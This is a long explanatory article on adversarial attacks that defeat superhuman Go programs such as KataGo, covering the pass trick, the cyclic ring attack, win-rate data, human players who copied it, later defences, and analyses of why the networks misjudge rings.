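The best evidence against the first objection is that when KataGo searches, under the same rules, it finds that passing loses and plays on. Tony Wang wrote in a LessWrong comment, quoted by Mind Matters (2022), that with little search KataGo "does not have the foresight to avoid this". One critic in the thread looked up the definition of pass-alive and conceded that "the authors are right, I am wrong".

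The second objection is harder to dismiss. A commenter argued that the network is meant to give a quick first impression and the search is meant to correct it. Teaching the network to recognise such odd positions might use up capacity that it needs for normal ones, or make KataGo play on pointlessly against people. Another commenter thought KataGo deserved some credit for passing where a person would want it to. Wu, posting as lightvector, called the result valid and potentially interesting to people who study the robustness of machine learning, but not of practical interest to Go players.

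The passing trick was weak evidence that a superhuman player could have a serious blind spot. KataGo's network did misjudge the positions under rules it had trained on, but the mistake depended on a convention that people don't use, and a few visits of search corrected it.

Some specialists objected instead that textbooks on multi-agent systems already explain why simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. The researchers replied that most of the machine-learning experts they asked had expected the attack to fail.

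One critic, the strong amateur player Kellin Pelrine, argued in xutw21's Reddit thread that the trick was "not an attack on the model so much as" on the way people had documented and implemented Tromp-Taylor rules. Pelrine later joined the project as its Go expert and co-authored the final paper.

### Taking away the pass

The simplest way to settle the argument was to stop KataGo from passing too soon. The researchers changed its code so that, after each search, it ruled out passing if it had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory, roughly the area its pass-alive groups enclose. They also barred it from playing inside that territory, because a program that could not pass might otherwise fill in its own eyes and lose safe groups. KataGo already had a routine for finding pass-alive groups, which used an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976.

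With this pass-alive defence, KataGo won all 1,600 test games against the pass-adversary. So the pass-adversary's wins had depended entirely on KataGo's passes.

The defence made KataGo keep playing long after a game was decided, which would annoy human opponents. It also made KataGo misplay seki, a standoff in which neither player wants to move first. In one example, two empty points lay between a black group and a white one, and whoever played on either point would let the other side capture. KataGo, as Black, was winning by 8.5 points and only had to pass, which the ordinary version did. The defended version had to play on one of the two points, lost its stones and ended up 25.5 points behind.

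The researchers found this problem when they trained another adversary, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network. It set up such standoffs repeatedly. It beat the defended KataGo but lost to the ordinary one, so the weakness it exploited came from the repair.

They also repeated the original attack with a longer curriculum. The new adversary began against a very early KataGo network and worked through eleven networks without search, all with the pass-alive defence. It then faced the defended Latest with 2 visits, 4, 8, and eventually 131,072. From 2 visits onwards, it had to win 75% of its games before the number of visits increased.

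Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the estimate for KataGo, although the adversary played fewer than 2% as many games. Each game took more compute mostly because the victim examined thousands of positions before each move.

The result was the cyclic adversary, the program that captured rings. It beat KataGo in most games, even when KataGo played at superhuman settings. It did so with or without the pass-alive defence, so the attack did not depend on that defence.

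### How opinion turned

The paper was poorly received before the new attack came out. Press reports had spread quickly, and Slashdot's *New Go-Playing Trick Defeats World-Class Go AI, But Loses To Human Amateurs* repeated an Ars Technica article suggesting that almost any deep-learning system might have similar weaknesses. Wu said on the forum that he was a bit sad about the misunderstandings. In mid-November, a player there found that the paper's public reviews from ICLR, the machine-learning conference the researchers had submitted it to, were negative. The same player reported in February 2023 that ICLR had rejected the paper.

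But by then many players had changed their minds. The cyclic attack had reached the Online Go Server's forum on November 30. A contributor to the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* wrote that the researchers had mostly deserved the harsh criticism of their first version, but that the new one was "like a redemption story". On Life in 19x19, a player noticed that KataGo's opponent had no dead stones on the board at the end of one new game, so the attack couldn't be the old trick. Another thought that some of KataGo's mistakes were worse than those of a mid-level amateur. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter said that the new attack resolved the complaint about winning on a technicality.

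Wang and colleagues published the revised paper in 2023 at ICML, another leading conference. They had changed "Professional-Level" in the title to "Superhuman". *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the community site MetaFilter, gave a similar account, in which some players had dismissed the first draft and the later work looked very different.

Players also started trying the new attack. In the Online Go Server thread, one of them posted a win against a KataGo program set to 50 visits. *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), a later forum discussion, gives that player's rank as 5 kyu, an intermediate amateur level. The game used Japanese rules, under which players remove dead stones before counting, so the old scoring trick could not have worked.

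## The cyclic attack on the board and how often it wins

The cyclic adversary lets KataGo build an enormous lead and then captures one very large group. Kellin Pelrine, the project's Go expert, analysed a typical win, and the full record is on the *Game analysis* page of the project's website. In that game, KataGo played Black with the pass-alive defence and 1,600 visits per move, well above the number needed for superhuman play. The adversary played White with 600 visits. It was an earlier version that had trained against KataGo at 256 visits or fewer.

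### One game in stages

The adversary played poor moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90%, and Pelrine agreed that a person in KataGo's position would have a large advantage in a serious game.

On move 20, the adversary started a small square group in one quarter of the board. A competent player would have considered these stones dead. Elsewhere the adversary played mostly on the second and third lines, near the edge, and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helps later, because KataGo is then so strong in the centre that it often doesn't answer white moves there.

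On move 74, the adversary began to use its dead stones. It surrounded the black stones in the top left over more than a hundred moves. By then those stones had connected into a ring, with white stones both inside and outside. A person would notice at this point that the ring was isolated and start counting its liberties. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% in such games.

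The white stones inside take up space where the ring could have made eyes. They don't need two eyes themselves, because they only have to survive longer than the ring does. Suppose White needs five more moves to capture the ring, and Black needs seven to capture the stones inside. White wins that capturing race even if Black moves first, and the inner stones are then no longer surrounded. A player in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* worked this out from the first published games, writing that the attacker was feeding KataGo dead groups to take up liberties from within, and that KataGo seemed to treat their death as certain.

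KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189 and still won by a huge margin, but it played a different move, after which the ring could not be saved. The adversary captured it, and the game ended 109 moves after that mistake, with White ahead by 83.5 points. Pelrine thought that any person who normally played at KataGo's level would find the saving moves trivial, and that even someone who had played for a few months might find them. Tseng and colleagues agree that it is easy to tell novices how to defend against the attack.

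Capturing a ring usually decides the game because, under area scoring, one player loses the point each captured stone occupied and the other normally gains it. Capturing sixty stones therefore shifts the score by about 120 points. The adversary gives up so much of the board to set up the capture that it loses badly if the plan fails. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's site, lists ten games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by more than 150.

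The plan also needs space on the board, and Wang and colleagues found that the adversary built rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines.

### Win rates and cost

Wang's team tested the final version of the adversary against KataGo's 2022 network with and without the pass-alive defence. The adversary had trained against the defended version, but people use the ordinary one. The two versions are about equally strong. With 2,048 visits each, the defended version won 461 of 1,000 games against the ordinary one.

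| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins against defended KataGo | Adversary's wins against ordinary KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% of 1,048 games | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | — | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | — | 72% of 50 games |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo searches 32 times as much as it is estimated to need for superhuman play. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. That is about 125 times as many visits as ELF OpenGo used when it beat professionals 20–0.

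The last two rows are less precise because they cover only 50 games each. The true win rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84% for the 72% result, and from about 69% to 91% for the 82% result. The difference between the two could therefore be chance, although both are clearly below 97.3%. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers split the ten-million-visit search across 1,024 parallel threads, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker than if it made the same number of visits one after another.

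The final adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single GPU, but it was winning most of its games much earlier. After about 750 GPU-days (4.7% of KataGo's training compute), it won 64.6% of its games against defended KataGo with 4,096 visits, and after about 1,206 (7.6%) it won 94%. The remaining thousand or so GPU-days raised that win rate by less than two percentage points. Much of that compute went into games against KataGo with far more search, which probably helped more at the highest search settings.

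### KataGo's confidence during the game

In a typical loss, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring.

*Game analysis* also follows KataGo's estimates through a game in which it played White with 4,096 visits:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
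| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the ring on move 273 and won by 140.5 points. KataGo's estimates swung during a ko fight. One plausible explanation is that its search found the capture when it was only a few moves away, then missed it again when a ko threat delayed it. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

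Wang and colleagues averaged the error in KataGo's win predictions over many games, using a standard penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. If KataGo gives itself a 99% chance and loses, *p* is 0.01 and the penalty is 4.6. For a 50% estimate, the penalty is 0.69 whether KataGo wins or loses. In the games KataGo lost, the average penalty stayed above the self-play level for most of the game and came close to it only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

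However, a high win estimate can be a correct judgment of the position. In the first game, Black was winning until move 189, provided that it defended the ring in time. KataGo's estimate up to then was a bad prediction mainly because KataGo was about to fail to defend. After move 189 the position was lost, so a high estimate was wrong. According to FAR AI, KataGo can keep predicting a win for many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

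### What more search repairs

With unlimited search, KataGo would examine every continuation and never make a mistake. The adversary's win rates in the first table fall as KataGo searches more, but this alone doesn't show that KataGo evaluates rings better. More search also makes the adversary's predictions of KataGo's replies less accurate, and it might lead KataGo to build fewer rings. Wang and colleagues compare this last possibility to a person who hates mushrooms, and who is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one, however bad they are at identifying them.

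To distinguish between these explanations, Pelrine chose ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each that it could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more search in those positions.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo ranked a winning move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
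| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

So search helps with the judgment itself, at least against the earlier adversary that played these games. The final adversary set longer traps. In 25 wins by the earlier version against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 25 by the final version against KataGo at ten million, the researchers counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself. The average rose from 6.4 to 8.4. Six of the earlier traps were three moves long, while none of the later ones was shorter than five.

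The adversary's training history also suggests that longer traps defeat search. Less than halfway through training, it was already beating KataGo's network when the network played without search, usually without forming a ring. It lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with kos and single stones that KataGo could capture on its next move. KataGo could often save the group as late as the move before the capture, and with 4,096 visits it almost always won. The adversary soon switched mainly to rings, but it did not consistently beat KataGo with search until near the end of training, when its traps grew longer.

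The most extreme test used five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. The researchers gave it a billion visits at its last chance to win in each game, and it still chose a losing move in all five. Positions from lost games are harder than average, and five is a small sample. But a billion visits is around a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other, so more hardware is not a practical fix.

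David Wu, posting as hexahedron in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, gave part of the explanation. He wrote that ten million visits might not be enough to find the right sequence if it contains several consecutive moves that the network rates as unlikely, because the search is slow to try each of them.

The search formula from the first section shows how quickly the number of visits needed grows. Suppose a move has a policy probability of one in a thousand, and its value looks 0.1 lower than that of the favourite. The search first tries it after about 8,300 visits, when the bonus 1.1 × 0.001 × √N reaches 0.1. Now suppose the move is good only if an equally unlikely move follows it. The search has to take the first move about 8,300 times before it tries the second. If the first move keeps looking 0.1 worse, that takes more than 500 billion visits in total. The numbers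 will differ in real positions, but a search of a billion visits can clearly miss a line that needs two unlikely moves in a row.

### What more search does for the adversary

Extra search helped the adversary even less. Against defended KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more than 600 didn't help and may have hurt. It seems to depend little on looking further ahead.

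More accurate predictions of KataGo's replies helped in some positions. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those it had been winning before it made a mistake. The researchers returned to the last winning position in each of the five games and used A-MCTS-R, the version that also runs a search for KataGo's replies. With 10 visits for each predicted reply, the adversary found the right move in two of the five positions. It found three with 100 visits and all five with 100,000. Winning all five games would have raised its record from 41 wins out of 50 to 46.

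Simulating 100 visits for each reply would add roughly 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, still far fewer than KataGo's million. This adversary could therefore probably have done better than the 82% in the first table.

Pelrine also studied ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. All ten games contained a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo save the group. In some of these games, the adversary delayed the capture because it had predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend.

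In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, either by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. Pelrine found that KataGo might have played most of these moves anyway to finish off a game it was winning easily, so they don't necessarily show that it had detected the danger.

A much weaker KataGo network, the very early one that the adversary faced at the start of its training, sometimes escaped in a similar way. When the adversary began building large groups with few liberties, its win rate against this network fell, even as it was beating the strongest network playing without search. The weak network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do. The researchers think some of these moves happened to save the group, and that the network was no better at recognizing the trap.

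### Losing to beginners

The adversary is weak against people. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, won both of his games against the strongest cyclic adversary. He won by 65.5 points as White and by 36.5 as Black, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's site.

The researchers also let the public play the adversary on the KGS Go server for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, which is a novice's rank. Kyu ranks count down to 1 as players improve, and the stronger dan ranks come after that. These games confirmed both results, since novices could beat the adversary while other Go programs lost to its rings.

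One problem with this test is that the adversary predicted its human opponents' moves by assuming they played like KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against KataGo networks unlike those it had trained against.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any novice, and novices beat the adversary. This cycle meets the non-transitivity test that Wang's team had set for an attack. A single rating scale can't represent these results. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo and therefore far above every human professional. Its games against people put it near the bottom of the amateur ranks.

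### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

The researchers also tested the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training (zero-shot transfer). It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. With these settings, both programs beat KataGo with 128 visits in most games, so they were probably superhuman too.

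These rates are higher than the best professionals would achieve. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), even the strongest human players would struggle to win 1% of games against such programs. A player who won 3.5% of games against the top professional of 2022 would be rated about 3270, the level of a strong professional. The attacking program loses to novices, so it would be expected to win essentially no games against superhuman programs. The samples are small, but the low end of the plausible range for its win rate is about 1% against ELF OpenGo and nearly 3% against Leela Zero.

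The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and those predictions were often wrong. *Transfer*, the project's page on these games, includes two of the wins over Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. Komi was 6.5, so the adversary finished both games with all 361 points on the board. The researchers had turned off resignation, so the games continued for 625 and 778 moves.

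*Vision transformer* describes a later test in which the adversary, again with no further training, won 2.5% of games against a program built on a transformer, a different type of neural network. The program used 512 visits. This is weaker evidence about superhuman play, because the researchers estimated that the program was still just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

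## People who beat the programs by hand

The cyclic adversary could query KataGo's own network before every move, which no person can do during a game. Kellin Pelrine studied the adversary's game records until he understood the idea behind them, then beat several strong programs without computer help during the games.

A LessWrong post estimated from American tournament records that Pelrine had been about 6 dan when he was active. It compared this rank to that of an international master in chess, who is an expert but well below the world's best.

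### The match on KGS

Pelrine's longest series was on the KGS server against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that had no connection to the researchers. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest program available there at the time. According to *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

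That is a win rate of 93%, although with only 15 games the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine also won after giving the program handicaps of three, five and nine stones, even though a professional given nine stones would expect to beat anyone.

The researchers give JBXKata005's rank but not how much it searched, so other games are better evidence about superhuman play. Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move, nearly 800 times the estimated superhuman threshold. KataGo used a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament, which was probably at least as strong as the 2022 network the adversary had trained against. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move and won six of nine games against it at 4,096. Each win at 100,000 visits was a single game, so neither shows how often a person can win at that setting.

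The Financial Times reported the KGS match in February 2023, and other outlets repeated the story. Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* gives the score as 14 of 15 and describes Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. Both details fit the other sources. Slashdot also calls the flaw "previously unknown", but Wu already knew about it. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* names the opponent as KataGo, which is only roughly right because all 15 games were against JBXKata005. In the first post of *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a Go player asked which program had lost.

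### What Pelrine had to learn

The plan has the same stages as the adversary's, but Pelrine had to carry them out by judgment. The researchers published key positions from four of his wins:

| Opponent | Shape for the ring laid out | Ring surrounded | Program resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
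| JBXKata005, even game | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine-stone handicap | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

The first skill is getting the program to build the ring. Pelrine places a group for the program to surround, then makes the moves that connect the ring attractive for ordinary reasons. By move 95 of the game against KataGo, he had created a position where Black's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. This was harder in the nine-stone game because Black's handicap stones surrounded the area from the start.

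Pelrine then has to time the attack. The program can often save the ring by capturing one of the groups around it, but it may miss the danger if it has to start early. Suppose the program is Black, White's surrounding group has three liberties, the ring has more, and the two share none. Black can wait until the ring is also down to three, because Black will still capture first if it moves first from there. White is then only three moves from capturing the ring, and a search may well find that capture. If the surrounding group has eight liberties, Black must start while the ring still has eight, when the capture is much further away. Pelrine therefore tries to give his surrounding groups plenty of liberties before he openly threatens the ring.

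The attack doesn't always go smoothly. Against Leela Zero, he passed up a safe connecting move to surround the ring, and even then the program could have survived by capturing one of the surrounding groups. In the nine-stone game, the wall around the ring had so many defects that JBXKata005 could easily have lived or captured important stones, but it found none of the moves to do so.

Finally, the capture has to be big enough to win the game. Capturing a 40-stone ring shifts the score by about 80 points, which is enough if the program would otherwise win by 60 but not if it would win by 100. Pelrine therefore has to hold enough of the rest of the board while he sets the trap. His one loss in the KGS match came from failing to do this.

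### Other players try it

Players on the Online Go Server's forum had started working out the method before the press reported on Pelrine. In the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one contributor posted diagrams and explained that a player only had to surround KataGo's ring from inside and outside. When asked whether it was really that easy, the contributor replied, "How to force Kata to create big circle-shaped group is another question".

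Another player soon got KataGo to let a large group die but still lost, and concluded that the rest of the board needed more attention. The 5-kyu player mentioned earlier then posted a win against a program with 50 visits. Fifty visits is below the estimated superhuman threshold, but if the program used KataGo's 2022 network, its rating would have been about 3700, the level of a leading professional. An intermediate amateur would ordinarily have no chance against an opponent that strong.

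Stronger players copied the attack too. In the LessWrong discussion, Wang's team wrote that someone on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, appeared to have used it to beat various versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* describes a demonstration by Nick Sibicky, another strong amateur. A contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS* also mentioned reports of people using it on the Fox server, but gave no games or names.

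It is less clear how good a player has to be. FAR AI calls the strategy simple enough for an amateur to replicate, and Gleave and colleagues say it can be taught to a person who then wins unaided. The LessWrong post told its readers they probably couldn't do it themselves. "Amateur" covers everyone from beginners to players like Pelrine, who has the best-documented wins against programs that search a lot. The 5-kyu player's win suggests that much less skill is enough when the program searches little.

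People need a better understanding of Go to make up for two advantages the adversary had over them. It had played over a million games against KataGo, according to PC Gamer, and it could check KataGo's likely replies as it went. This is how it beats KataGo more reliably than people do while playing like a novice.

### Which programs have lost to people

Wang and colleagues report that other people have used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. FineArt is a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent, so attackers could not inspect its network. A player can therefore learn the attack by playing against a public program and then use it on a closed one.

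The evidence varies a good deal from program to program:

| Program | Evidence that the weakness affects it |
|---|---|
| KataGo | Published wins by Pelrine, and wins by other players |
| Leela Zero | Published wins by Pelrine, and wins by other players |
| ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Sai | Wins by people, which Wang and colleagues report without scores or settings |
| Golaxy | Tseng and colleagues list it as vulnerable but describe no game |
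| MiniGo | Wu found that it misjudged test positions |

Only the first three rows are evidence that a person has won. A program that misjudges a ring in a test position may still be hard to beat, because its style of play might make such rings harder to set up. Wu thinks programs probably do differ in this way, but he expects an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would win consistently.

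### Against repaired networks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training games. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved networks, and Pelrine studied the adversaries' games too. He tried three of the new attacks on KataGo's strongest network from December 2023 and used a ring attack on the researchers' transformer-based program.

| Opponent | Attack | Visits in the game he won | Other attempts |
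|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1 (no search) | Several failures at 256 and 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring around a distinctive inner shape | 512 | Won only after more than 20 tries |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Larger ring | 4,096 | Won on the third try |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | The easiest of the four, according to Tseng and colleagues |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, the program needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back. The superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and the attacker's dead group comes back to life.

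*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes Pelrine's win with this attack. He prepared three places where KataGo might offer a gift. He turned down the first offer, on move 177, because KataGo could have answered with a threat to capture four stones. Such a threat changes the board, which makes the recapture legal. He accepted gifts on moves 193 and 215, and KataGo resigned soon afterwards. In some earlier attempts, he received a gift but was too far behind for it to matter.

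With more search, KataGo stopped offering gifts, even when Pelrine had set up the right shapes. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search that area enough to find what happens next. The attacker has to balance the value of moves across the whole board, which is very hard to do by eye. The ring attacks don't need this balance, since they generally work better the less KataGo searches near the ring.

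The win at 512 visits took the most ingenuity. Copying the adversary's shapes had failed repeatedly because KataGo kept responding to the danger in time, so Pelrine added a diversion. On move 277 he threatened to cut off a string of white stones attached to the ring and also filled one of the ring's liberties. If KataGo had connected the string to save it, the whole ring would have died. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the string, but it was still well ahead and could have saved the ring by capturing some of the stones inside. It played elsewhere again, and when Pelrine filled another liberty, KataGo could no longer win the capturing race.

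This threat looked natural because capturing the string was valuable in itself. The adversary does not seem to use such diversions, so Pelrine had added this one himself. When the researchers gave KataGo 4,096 visits at the critical moment, it still chose the wrong move.

The larger ring was much easier to copy. Pelrine struggled most to make the group inside big enough without letting KataGo invade it or connect the ring to its other stones. He also gave the surrounding groups many liberties and encouraged KataGo to make an eye in the ring, because these features had helped some earlier attacks. KataGo could have saved itself as late as move 232 by forcing a seki, a standoff that would have given it time to capture another group.

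These results are much less one-sided than the KGS match. Pelrine needed more than 20 tries to win once at 512 visits, which suggests that the extra training had made KataGo considerably harder for a person to beat. But he still won at 512 and 4,096 visits, both well above the researchers' superhuman threshold of 64. He didn't publish a win against the stronger network of May 2024, which had also trained on positions from two of the newer attacks.

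### Professionals against the transformer program

The researchers also paid two professionals to play the transformer program to measure its ordinary strength. Neither used the ring attack. The program had 65,536 visits per move, and the researchers estimated its rating at 3848, around that of a top professional. It played 1,000 ranked games on KGS and reached ninth place.

Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, played with 90 minutes plus overtime and lost by 12 points. He thought he might have fallen behind early and missed better moves in the middle of the game.

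Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, played two faster games, with five minutes plus overtime. He won the first with the Flying Dagger. The program made several mistakes in the opening sequence and never caught up. For the second game, Li agreed to avoid that pattern at the researchers' request. On move 11 the program gave him a chance to play it, but he chose a simpler line. He was ahead for parts of the game but lost by four points, according to *Vision transformer*.

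Three games, two of them fast, are not enough to show how strong the program is. Still, Li's results suggest that knowing a program's weak spot can matter more than a small difference in general strength. Pelrine's win is a more extreme example, because he ranks below both professionals but beat the same program at the same setting by getting it to build a ring.

### What the computer found and what people could do with it

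KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it or studied with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before a computer discovered how to steer KataGo into such positions in game after game. In the later attacks, an adversary program also found each new variation before Pelrine learned it.

Players on the forum then worked out the idea from only a few game records, and Pelrine used it against programs that the adversary had never trained against.

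Some people in the LessWrong discussion doubted that this counted as a human win, because finding the attack had taken so much computing power. The original poster replied that a chess player who uses a computer to find the flaw in Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening still has to win the game. Nobody could memorise replies to everything Carlsen might do, so the computer would have to supply an idea the player could apply in new positions. Pelrine's games fit that description, because he had no fixed sequence to repeat, and against the repaired KataGo he had to add a trick he had not learned from the adversary's games.

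## Why the networks misjudge a ring of stones

KataGo, Leela Zero and the other programs that lose to ring attacks were trained separately, so the cause is probably something they have in common. They use the same type of neural network, and they learn mostly from their own games. David Wu thinks both contribute, because KataGo's network counts a ring's liberties more than once and ordinary games contain too few rings to correct the mistake. Later experiments support his claim about the shortage of rings better than his claim about counting liberties.

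### How a network might count liberties

The public programs all used convolutional networks, and closed ones such as FineArt probably did too. Each layer of a convolutional network computes new numbers for every point on the board from the previous layer's numbers at that point and the eight points around it, so information moves only one point per layer. Wu compares this to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line.

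A large group can have liberties on opposite sides of the board, so the network needs a way to add them up. Wu suggests that it learns to pass running totals along the group. Suppose a black stone in the middle of a row has one liberty, directly above it. It receives a total of three liberties from the stones to its east and one from the stones to its west. It passes four to the west (three plus its own) and two to the east (one plus its own). Its count for the whole group is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Once the totals from both ends have arrived, every stone in the row has the same correct count.

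The method also works for groups with branches, because a total passed from stone to stone never returns to a stone it has left. In a ring, the total comes back around to the same stone, and that stone's liberties are counted again.

To avoid this, the network would have to record which stones each total already includes. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write a routine that explores a map without listing the places it has visited. The routine works if the paths only branch, but it never finishes if they form a loop. Wu argues that the correct method would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn.

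The networks handle small rings well, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape and such shapes come up constantly in training.

### A race with the wrong count

In a hypothetical example, a black ring of 24 stones has six liberties, and the white group inside it has eight. The groups share no liberties, neither has an eye, and each of the ring's liberties touches only one stone in the ring.

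For a stone in the ring with no liberties of its own, the clockwise and anticlockwise totals are each six once they have passed through the other 23 stones. Their sum at that stone is 12, and another lap in each direction would make it 24.

White needs six moves to capture the ring, while Black needs eight to capture the group inside. Even if Black moves first, White wins the capturing race with two liberties to spare. If the ring had 12 liberties, Black would win easily.

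The double count also delays the warning. Suppose White fills the ring's liberties one at a time while Black plays elsewhere, and the white group keeps its eight:

| Ring's real liberties | Doubled count | Who wins if Black starts the race now | Who wins by the doubled count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | Black | Black |
| 7 | 14 | White | Black |
| 4 | 8 | White | Black |
| 3 | 6 | White | White |

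Black has to start the race while the ring still has eight liberties, but the doubled count shows no danger until only three are left. This would explain why KataGo's win estimate can stay high long after the ring is lost.

KataGo's inputs mark groups with three liberties or fewer, yet its win estimate often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured. So the network seems to treat some rings as safe even when its input shows how few liberties they have left.

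In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that one of his first improvements was to let KataGo's network combine information from the whole board within a single layer. Information therefore doesn't always have to travel point by point, which helps the network judge who is ahead or whether there are ko threats in a distant corner. But a summary of the whole board probably wouldn't show which liberties belong to which group, so it might not help with rings.

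In the forum thread about the 2022 attack, lightvector suggested that the network repeatedly counts a ring's eyes as well as its liberties, which would make the ring look safer than it is. In the interview, Wu describes a rule of thumb that an eye is usually unreliable if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. That rule fails for the two-headed dragon, whose eyes look unreliable but keep it alive. A network that relied on the rule would evaluate a living ring as dead. The attack depends on the opposite error, in which KataGo evaluates a dying ring as safe.

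Wu therefore considers more than one mechanism, and he says in the interview that people are "not entirely sure why" networks make these mistakes.

### Breaking the ring

One Go player doubted that counting fully explained the misjudgment, because KataGo solves simpler problems involving groups with inside liberties. Wu replied that this supported his explanation, because if KataGo handles inside liberties well in ordinary groups but fails when a large ring is present, the ring must be causing the failure.

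Wu had tested this by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. He broke the ring with a crosscut, a square of four stones in which each colour holds two opposite corners, so that neither pair connects. The inner group still could not escape, but the surrounding stones no longer formed a closed loop. KataGo then judged the position correctly. Wu saw the same pattern whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. He reported that this held across many positions, but gave no counts.

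Wang and colleagues made pairs of similar positions. In one pair, they swapped the colours of two neighbouring stones to break the ring, which left the score, every group's liberties and the best next moves unchanged. In another, from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone, which altered the score by at most a point. Many of KataGo's networks evaluated the two positions in each pair very differently.

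These tests are good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, but they don't show that the network counts liberties twice. Any method that works on branching groups and fails on rings would give the same result.

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo also misjudges some rings with one stone missing. Perhaps the network treats stones as connected when they could easily link up, which is usually sensible. If so, a crosscut would fix the error by ruling out that link.

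The network also has trouble with the liberties of large groups that don't form rings. The adversary's earlier attacks mostly captured such groups, although they rarely worked when KataGo used search.

### Looking inside the network

Wang's team also looked for the error in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before its output. Each layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels, and each channel is a map with one number for every point on the board. The researchers ran the network without search on both positions in a pair and compared the activations layer by layer.

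At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out in a position the researchers had built by hand and in one from a real game. The difference was fainter in a third pair, where the ring was alive and KataGo was winning. As a check, the researchers made a similar small change to a position in which the ring was already broken, and the channels showed nothing unusual.

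The researchers then compared the 2022 network with eight others from earlier and later in KataGo's training, the last two of which had trained on ring positions. In the most recent network, the same channels at layer 26 had changed in much the same way as when the researchers broke the ring. Training on rings had therefore altered the part of the network that reacts most strongly to them.

The error may start before layer 26, since the networks trained on rings began to diverge from the 2022 network earlier, gradually after about layer 11 and sharply by layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues say that the channels may not be the root cause.

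The channels might only reflect the network's judgment of who is winning. They change across the whole board, and their sign depends on whose turn it is. Breaking the ring also changes KataGo's win estimate sharply, so any channel that tracks the estimate would change too. The check with the already broken ring can't rule this out, because the change in that check didn't affect who was winning.

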